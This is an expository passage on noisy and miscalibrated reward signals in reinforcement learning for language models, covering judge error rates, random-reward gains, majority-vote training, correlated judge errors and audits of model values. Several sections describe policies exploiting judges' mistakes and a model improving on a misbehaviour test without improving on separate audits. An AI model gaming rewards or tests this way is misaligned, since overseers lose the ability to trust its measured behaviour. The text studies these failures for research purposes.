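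| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction around J = 0, but it gives less support to the claim about fate. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended. Many developers also add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. That point depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

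The two runs with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the outcome, since false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast the remaining error shrinks late in training, but those rates imply that false negatives should do more damage. In their theory, the error falls as 1/t² (where t is training time) if there are no false negatives, and only as 1/t if there are some.

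Their main equation explains the result better, through σ. At the start, about 13% of the programs were correct. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, only about 17% of the accepted programs would be correct, so acceptance is weak evidence that a program is correct. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, every accepted program is correct, though few are accepted. At that starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. This advantage disappears at an accuracy of one half and reverses above it. The finding that false positives do more harm is therefore about hard problems, and these experiments didn't include a policy that already solved most of its problems.

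Other results that Gupta and Joshi report fit the theory less well. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the theory predicts no learning, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The algorithm may have amplified useful behaviors the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before, and in both cases the model's state before this training can affect the result more than J does.

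A third difficulty is that a judge's errors may not be random. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than when it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers are equally common, 81% accuracy means J = 0.62, which should be more than enough for the policy to improve. The most likely explanation is that the errors weren't random. If a judge is wrong about particular kinds of answer, the policy learns to produce those kinds, and a single average error rate doesn't reveal this.

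### Correcting the updates

Applying the correction (r − a)/J to the rewards would not change the advantages in Group Relative Policy Optimization. Subtracting a from every reward lowers the group's mean by a, and dividing every reward by a positive J also divides the standard deviation by J, so normalisation cancels both changes. With two answers accepted out of eight, the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58. Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues therefore correct the updates after the algorithm has normalised the rewards, as do Omar El Mansouri and colleagues.

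Cai and colleagues proposed two methods. Their backward correction inverts the error model as above, needs both error rates, and becomes noisy when J is small. Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. One rate can be enough if, for example, updates are weighted by b for accepted answers and by b − 1 for rejected ones. With b = 0.1, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, while a wrong answer has an average weight of −J, whatever a is. On average, training leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the share of correct ones.

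The gains from correction depend on how closely the errors match the assumed error model. When Cai and colleagues added artificial false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers' natural errors, the gain over an uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models from a labelled calibration set and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Their training setup left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. In a short test with artificial noise, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score by about six points, so some of the damage they set out to correct may have come from the setup.

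Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, which is often false. One verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. A correction based on the average error rate would be too weak for the hardest problems and too strong for the easiest. In a different study, the answer keys contained mistakes that matched the model's own, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

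### Judges that report a probability

A checker can also report a probability that an answer is correct. Its readings are calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a reward of this kind from a judge that never sees the answer key. The judge gives a probability to each of two options, "correct" and "incorrect". Because language models tend to favour an option for its position in a list, they asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probability with a curve that has one parameter for stretching and one for shifting. They fitted the curve to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept it fixed during training.

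They used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, so this model didn't show the strange gains of the earlier Qwen model.

The experiment doesn't establish that calibration caused the improvement. A rival judge with the same underlying model and calibration procedure, but a standard way of reading off the probability, reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges was within the noise. No run used an uncalibrated version of either judge. Each reward also had only one run, and the judge is a product of the researchers' own company.

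More unusually, they scored every sampled answer against the answer key in the background during training, so they could compare the reward with the truth as the policy changed. They grouped answers by reward and compared the average reward in each group with the share that was correct. Across 25,600 answers, the typical difference was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the rival. Their judge was slightly too cautious throughout, by 0.04 to 0.06, and the gap didn't grow.

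The calibration was less accurate elsewhere. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The trained policy improved to 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference that could also be chance. On code, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading code without running it, so it can't detect which unusual input will make the code fail.

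Probabilities can become miscalibrated on hard problems even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With the earlier checker, where a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, 75% of accepted answers are correct when 40% of all answers are correct, so 0.75 is the right probability to attach to an acceptance. When only 17% of all answers are correct, that share drops to 48%, and 0.75 is far too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their two parameters to answers of mixed difficulty, so they had some of the same problem. As a policy improves during training, more of its answers are correct, and a fixed probability becomes too low.

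### When a calibration goes out of date

The error rates can also change over time. NIST's *Type A evaluations for calibration designs*, a handbook page from the American standards institute, requires a calibration's uncertainty to include changes in the measuring process over time. In training, the error rates can change even if the checker stays the same, because every update changes the outputs it measures.

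Gupta and Joshi's survey gives its clearest figures for a verifier that judged answers without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the verifier's true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so its false-positive rate, a, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

If b stayed at 0.1, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. If 60% of the strong model's answers were correct, the mean reward would be 0.83 + 0.07 × 0.6, or about 0.87. Developers who corrected this with the old calibration would compute (0.87 − 0.32)/0.58 and conclude that about 95% of the answers were correct. They would get nearly the same figure if the true rate were 30%, because the reward would hardly depend on whether answers were correct.

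The researchers measured this decline across different models, outside reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens to a single policy during training. A study that followed training found that a fixed model for grading reasoning steps lost accuracy as the policy changed. But the false positives from one set of leaky code tests didn't increase over 800 steps, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge held steady for 100. The risk of drift therefore depends on the checker and the policy, and developers can't predict drift from a calibration made before training.

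Relying on such a calibration is like using a thermometer outside its tested range. Jalloh points out that the user must take an extra inductive step and assume that a thermometer with no noticeable error inside the tested range will have none outside it, where there is no established instrument to compare it with. Gmelin made that assumption in Siberia, and his mercury froze. Physicists can often reduce the risk with a theory of the instrument. Once they know that mercury freezes near −39°C, they know where a mercury thermometer stops working, and they can use an equation for thermal expansion to correct a measuring rod at temperatures they never tried.

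Developers have something like a theory for simple checkers, because they can read a rule's code and predict its errors on answers that no policy has yet written. For example, they can see that a rule will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". They have no comparable theory for predicting which new kinds of answer a language-model judge will misjudge. Unlike a traveller, a policy can also leave the tested range because training steers it toward the judge's mistakes.

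Instead of relying on a theory, researchers can recalibrate the instrument. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting their judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. When they refitted it on a hundred labelled programs, its typical error on code fell from 0.142 to 0.090. This takes little effort where an answer key or a good test suite can supply the labels. For medical advice or research proposals, people have to label the outputs, and as the policy improves, its mistakes may become harder for them to find too.

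## What repeating a measurement can and cannot remove

Calibration corrects errors already found and measured. When nobody knows what is wrong with a reading, the simplest response is to take another. How much that helps depends on what changes between the two.

### The error of an average

Suppose every reading is the true value plus a fixed systematic error, or bias, plus a random error. Averaging n readings leaves the bias alone and divides the variance of the random error (the square of its standard deviation) by n. The typical error of the average is then

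√(bias² + variance/n)

With a standard deviation of 10 and a bias of 3, one reading has a typical error of √(9 + 100), or about 10.4. Averaging a hundred readings reduces this to √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, but no number of readings brings it below 3. Most of the benefit comes early, since averaging eleven readings makes the random part about as small as the bias.

Repetition can also make an experimenter overconfident. If she judges her uncertainty by the scatter alone, she will report ±10 for one reading and ±1 for the average of a hundred. If she turns these into 98% confidence intervals, each should miss the true value only 2% of the time. The interval around one reading misses it about 3% of the time, but the interval around the average misses it about 75% of the time, because repetition has made the interval ten times narrower without reducing the systematic error.

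### Repeating in one laboratory and replicating in another

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that a laboratory's stated error often comes from a series of its own observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series can't reveal a bias that every observation shares. A second laboratory, with its own apparatus and staff, will usually have a different bias, so an error that is systematic within one laboratory can be random across many. If nine laboratories each take a hundred readings, and their biases are independent, typically 3 in size and equally likely to be high or low, the average of all nine has a typical error of about 1.05.

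Laboratories can share a bias. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one.

Physicists' stated uncertainties have often been too small. In their 1986 paper *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published estimates with later values. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98% interval, when this should have happened for only 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. The physicist David Bailey later analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. According to his abstract, quoted in the forum thread *Why do particle physicists use Gaussian error estimates?*, disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as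 common as a normal distribution implies.

In the social sciences, researchers usually test a result by having others run the study again. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The work was part of a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Most of the new studies were almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original, but they found a statistically significant result in the same direction for only 151 of the claims (55%). The figure was 49% when each paper was counted once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

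Part of this decline comes from selection. The project tried to replicate only positive results, and about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to pass the significance threshold than one that underestimates it. Random errors that would cancel across all studies therefore don't cancel across the published ones. A replication avoids this bias if its organisers report the result regardless of the outcome.

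A failed replication doesn't prove the original study wrong. Whether a replication counts as a failure depends partly on how success is defined, and thirteen definitions gave success rates from 29% to 75%. Replications also never repeat a study exactly. For example, someone repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its example has to choose between Obama and the current president, which requires a view about why the original study used Obama.

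### What training can repeat

Repetition in training usually means sampling several answers to one prompt. The spread among them shows how reliable the policy is on that prompt, and averaging removes some of the random variation. But if the answer key is wrong, the checker misgrades every sample. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight verdicts reduce random error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. The shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of the correlation.

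Developers can collect human ratings from several people. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had participants rate behaviour on two robotic tasks and found that the participants varied substantially. Comparing raters can expose such differences, and asking the same rater again can expose a change in standards. Kharyal and colleagues let their rating categories change during training because a rater's standards can change. Neither comparison would expose a preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for confident answers.

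Researchers can also repeat a whole training run with a new seed, the number that determines its random choices. In a study reported by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained against a model judge collapsed with five of ten seeds, mostly into giving empty answers. Researchers who tried only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the problem. Those who report only their best seed create the same selection bias as a journal that prints only positive results. New seeds don't help with a fault in the starting model or the test questions, because these are the same in every run.

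To test whether a result comes from the reward or from what one model had already learned, researchers need to repeat the experiment on another family of models that a different developer has trained on different text. This is the closest equivalent to replicating a result with different apparatus.

### The gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several different rewards. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500.

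| Reward | Which answers earned a 1 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Those matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Those containing a boxed expression | +13.8 |

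Despite having a J of zero, the random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. The effect mostly did not replicate on Llama and OLMo2 models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also found a clear gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but no lasting gain on a Llama model. The gain was therefore not a chance result from one laboratory. But a second group using the same model and test couldn't tell from the score alone what the gain consisted of. Researchers have since proposed three explanations.

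Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much each update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a typical setting, one update can raise that probability by at most 20% of its current value, so a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that random updates therefore favour whatever the model already does often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. When the researchers made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4% without training, but the same opening cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8%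 to 15.2%. With clipping turned off, random rewards gave no dependable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had seen the test questions before. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the text exactly in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate was zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, true rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance. The original experiments also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data cutoff, every reward except the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

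Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, think the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model already is on the training problems. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, too few by their calculation to carry a useful signal. In their repeated runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards, before the unclipped training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, didn't show similar gains.

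None of the three accounts is complete. The conflicting results on clipping make it a doubtful explanation, especially as both groups saw large differences between runs. The Llama model's improvement doesn't rule out contamination, because both its base model and its teacher showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the useful training signal random rewards destroy, and find that the loss is smaller when most answers are already correct. But that loss equals the whole signal that true rewards would have provided, and it is small for a strong model only because the model has less left to learn. The calculation can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why the model improves. But the failure on new arithmetic doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, since they expect random rewards to help only on problems the model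 already handles well.

Some of the gain may also come from a baseline that was too low, an objection Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised against several papers of this kind. In this case the baseline should have been 64.3% instead of 49.4%, according to figures in *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work by the chip company Graphcore. Random rewards would then have added 6.5 points and true rewards 14.2. Running more seeds would not reveal this error, because researchers subtract the same baseline from every run. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt's format. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models needn't reflect any real improvement in capability.

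The division between Qwen and other families may be too simple. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts after training on identical answers and rewards. Switching model families is therefore a rough way to vary what the model has already learned and how the prompt elicits it.

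Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. They don't all use the mathematical version or test it on MATH-500, so they don't all have the same problem. But agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies that use different models, because many of them could share a bias that comes from Qwen.

### Majority votes without an outside check

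Some developers train without an answer key by having the policy answer each question many times and rewarding the answers that match the most common one. This works when correct answers agree with each other and wrong answers vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by sampling Qwen2.5-3B 64 times on each MATH-500 problem. Frequent answers were generally correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but moderately frequent answers could be either.

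More samples help only if the correct answer is the policy's most likely answer. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer then wins the vote about four times in five with 64 samples, and nearly always with a thousand.

The rewards can be mostly right at first even if the votes are mostly wrong. At the start of one study that Gupta and Joshi report, only 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority was wrong, most of the other answers were wrong too, and they correctly received no reward. But training makes the policy give its majority answers more often, including the wrong ones. If it eventually gave only those same majority answers, the average reward would be at its maximum, but only 37% of the rewards would be correct.

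That didn't happen in the study itself, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a small set of problems that may have been in its training data. Longer training on larger sets has had worse results. In one run, about 80% of the rewards were correct at first but only 48% were some 260 steps later, even though the policy kept earning more of the proxy reward (the one that training used). In another study, the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

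Average scores can hide the damage. In a further study of three models, training left the models unable to solve 21.6% of problems they could solve before and able to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't. Yet single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose, probably because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. Shao and colleagues took their majority votes before training, so the labels couldn't change with the policy, but labels that were wrong at the start stayed wrong. A small amount of outside verification can prevent much of the damage because it supplies information that the policy's own answers don't contain, however many are sampled.

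## Cross-checking with independent instruments

To find an error that every repetition of a measurement shares, scientists measure the same quantity with instruments that work on different principles. If these instruments give the same wrong result, either their separate errors happen to coincide or something they have in common is causing the error in all of them.

The chance that faulty instruments agree by coincidence falls quickly as more are added. Suppose a faulty instrument has a one in ten chance of giving a reading close to any particular value. The chance that four more faulty instruments all give readings close to the first's is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. But this calculation does not rule out a common cause, because instruments with the same fault can agree every time.

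### Perrin's count of molecules

Early in the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin tried to settle the matter by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance, such as 18 grams of water.

Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, describes one method in detail. He suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow pigment, in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while water molecules knock them about, so the grains thin out with height as air does. Perrin assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a single molecule, which gives

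(RT/N) × ln(n₀/n) = v(Δ − δ)gh

The right side is the work needed to lift a grain of volume v and density Δ through a height h in water of density δ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On the left, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at the lower and upper levels. Perrin could measure every quantity in the equation except N.

Perrin counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last, and found concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The top and bottom figures give a value for Avogadro's number, N, of about 71 × 10²², and Perrin's own result was 70.5 × 10²². Because the calculation uses the grain's volume, which depends on the cube of its radius, a 5% error in the radius would change N by about 15%. Perrin therefore measured the radius in two ways. Counting the grains in a known amount of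 pigment gave 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre, and Stokes' law, which relates a small sphere's size to how fast it sinks, gave 0.213.

A second method uses radium instead of grains. Radium emits alpha particles, which turn into helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted these particles and found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion a second. Other measurements showed that a gram produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium a year. Together these figures give the number of atoms in a cubic millimetre of helium. The standard quantity of gas occupies 22.4 litres, which gives an N of about 62 × 10²².

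By 1913 Perrin had thirteen determinations.

| What physicists observed | Values of N, in units of 10²² |
| --- | --- |
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Grains suspended in liquid (four methods) | 65, 68.3, 68.8, 69 |
| Light scattered by fluids and by the sky | 75, 60 |
| Light from a hot black body | 64 |
| Charged droplets | 68 |
| Radioactivity (four methods) | 60, 62.5, 64, 71 |

If there were no molecules, measurements based on pigment grains, radium and the blue of the sky would be very unlikely to give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. Perrin thought their agreement made it almost certain that molecules exist, and nearly all chemists and physicists soon accepted that they do.

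### Shared assumptions

One objection is that Perrin's methods were not really independent. Every calculation assumes that molecules exist. The grain methods also depend on the assumption about energy, which Perrin admitted he couldn't assert without hesitation. The volume of the standard quantity of gas enters the radium calculation directly and the grain calculation through R, so an error in that volume would shift both results by the same percentage. Some shared assumptions may go unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that a false assumption undermines a thermometer reading whether or not the investigator knows they made it.

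However, a shared false assumption can explain agreement only if it would push all the results toward the same value. If matter were continuous, all thirteen calculations would rest on a false assumption, but that wouldn't make their answers match. Peter Kosso argues in *Observation* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that an observation that relies on other theories can still fairly test a theory if those other theories are independent of the one under test. Counting helium atoms doesn't involve the energy of pigment grains, so it is a fair check on Perrin's assumption about that energy.

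The objection is stronger against the exact value. The thirteen results average 66 × 10²², and eleven of them are above the modern figure of 60.2 × 10²². Given how widely the results scatter, independent errors would rarely have moved the average by more than about 2.5 × 10²², so some of the errors were probably shared. All four grain methods gave values 8% to 15% too high.

The value for charged droplets was not independent of Perrin's other work either. Robert Millikan had obtained 59, which was nearly right, but Perrin doubted Millikan's correction for friction on very small droplets. A colleague in Perrin's laboratory repeated the experiment and got 69, and Perrin then listed 68 as the method's value. His thirteen results were therefore very strong evidence that molecules exist, but much weaker evidence about whether N was nearer 60 or 70.

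### Counting effective votes

A formula from statistics gives the number of independent instruments that a set of partly dependent ones is worth. Suppose n instruments have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m fully independent instruments has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

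m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten instruments count as ten independent ones when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.25 no number of instruments counts as more than four.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main experiment, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to 1.99 votes.

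The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

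More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of this loss. Kohli tried one method that weights each model by its accuracy and another that infers error rates from the pattern of agreement. Across four datasets, the better of these closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated majorities. A third method, which used the correlations themselves to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Asking the models to reason step by step made things slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46.

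Kohli's definition of an error is questionable because nine models that share a reasonable minority reading of an ambiguous sentence pair count as sharing a mistake. This probably explains some of the correlation, but not most of it. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. RewardBench also doesn't take its answers from a vote.

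### More accurate judges, more similar errors

In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same developer made only slightly more correlated mistakes than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer models, comparing several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The judges included small models with publicly available weights and the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini.

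| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok only | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The better judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, though unlike the other two studies it found much higher correlations among models from the same developer. Stronger models' errors may be more alike because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. But they measured difficulty by how well the small models did, which may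 be a poor guide to what a frontier model finds hard.

The correlation is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5 votes. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

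A panel of judges can have more effective votes than another and still be less accurate. All eleven judges in the table were worth more effective votes than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, but their majority was right less often because the small models were so much worse. In a case created by Hossain and colleagues, a subgroup of judges with the same bias produced many wrong majorities, yet the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An average correlation across all pairs can hide a few judges that fail together.

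### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem affects developers who combine several reward models into an ensemble to stop a policy from exploiting the quirks of any one model. They might use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. Either can work if one model overrates a bad answer but the others don't. If all the models learned from the same human ratings, however, they will probably share the raters' biases, and even the lowest score will then be too high for a bad answer that exploits those biases.

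Changing only the random seed adds little independence. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge with different seeds, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy increased the group's effective number of votes by 0.11. These were judges rather than the usual kind of reward model, but reward models that differ only in their seeds have just as much in common.

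It is also unclear how well combined judges would work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accounts for correlations between judges and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but neither they nor Kohli trained a policy on the combined verdicts. Training would push a policy toward answers that all the judges wrongly accept, so the correlation on those answers could matter more than the average correlation on a fixed test.

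### A little outside verification

An instrument whose errors are unrelated to the judges' errors adds far more information than another similar judge. If nine judges are worth two independent votes, more judges with the same correlation can add at most about 0.3 of a vote, however many there are. One instrument of similar accuracy with unrelated errors adds a whole vote if it gets a third of the total weight.

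*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added such an instrument to majority-vote training. The policy answered each mathematics problem eight times, and only the most common answer went to the proof checker Lean, so eight answers needed only one check. If Lean accepted a proof of that answer, every response that gave it earned a reward. If not, the policy received a small penalty for the majority answer and a mixture of rewards and penalties for the others.

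Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 across nine benchmarks when trained with the Lean check, the same as when trained on the true answers, and 41.4 when trained with majority votes alone. For two smaller models, the Lean check came within 0.4 points of training on the true answers.

Lean works on a different principle from a vote, but the checking process is not fully independent of language models, because software must first turn each problem into a formal statement. About 15% of the answers that passed were wrong, compared with 24% of those that passed a language-model judge.

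One of the study's comparisons raises doubts about how precise its results are. One variant of the method rewarded the majority answer even when Lean had not accepted it. This variant scored up to 7.3 points lower than plain majority voting, and Chen, Fu and colleagues blame the reinforcement of false majorities. But as they describe it, the variant gives exactly the same rewards as plain majority voting, because both always reward the majority answer. The difference may therefore be due to chance in individual runs, and it is larger than the Lean check's lead over majority voting, which was between 0.9 and 2.8 points.

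Developers can also obtain correct answers for some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, did this for 20% of their training problems and compared several ways of choosing which ones. Their own method uses two small classifiers, whose inputs include the length of the policy's answers and how much those answers agree. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the other predicts how much correcting it would change the training signal. The method keeps the majority answers that seem most reliable, obtains correct answers where a correction should matter most, and discards the remaining problems.

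| Training signal for Qwen3-8B | Average score on six mathematics tests |
| --- | --- |
| Majority votes only | 36.5 |
| Correct labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| Correct labels for a targeted 20%, doubtful votes discarded | 43.6 |
| Correct labels for every problem | 44.6 |

Random labels didn't help because wrong majorities on the other problems still misled the training. The table also overstates the value of choosing labels well, since only the targeted method discarded doubtful votes. When Wang and colleagues used the true answers to find and correct the most misleading votes but kept all the others, the score was 39.5. The gains were also smaller on a 4-billion-parameter model, where targeted labels gave 37.1 and a full set gave 41.1.

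Even a poor outside instrument can help if developers use it carefully. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to votes that an external tool confirms. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool confirmed were correct, yet weighted voting beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the tool didn't confirm did harm. Confirmations that are mostly wrong can still be useful evidence if the tool's J is positive.

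### Independent audits of a model's values

Developers can cross-check a model's values as well as its answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training Anthropic's Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Developers who looked only at the test could easily have concluded that the models' values had improved. The audits could show otherwise because the training had not prepared the models for them.

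This is a success for cross-checking, but audits of this kind compare a model's behaviour with a written standard, so they can detect departures from the standard but not mistakes in it. Suppose the standard tells a model to keep every secret a user confides, which is wrong when someone's life is in danger. A model that keeps every secret will pass an interview, a simulated emergency and an inspection of its records. The audits' errors about whether the standard is right have a correlation of 1, so running more of them adds no evidence on that question.

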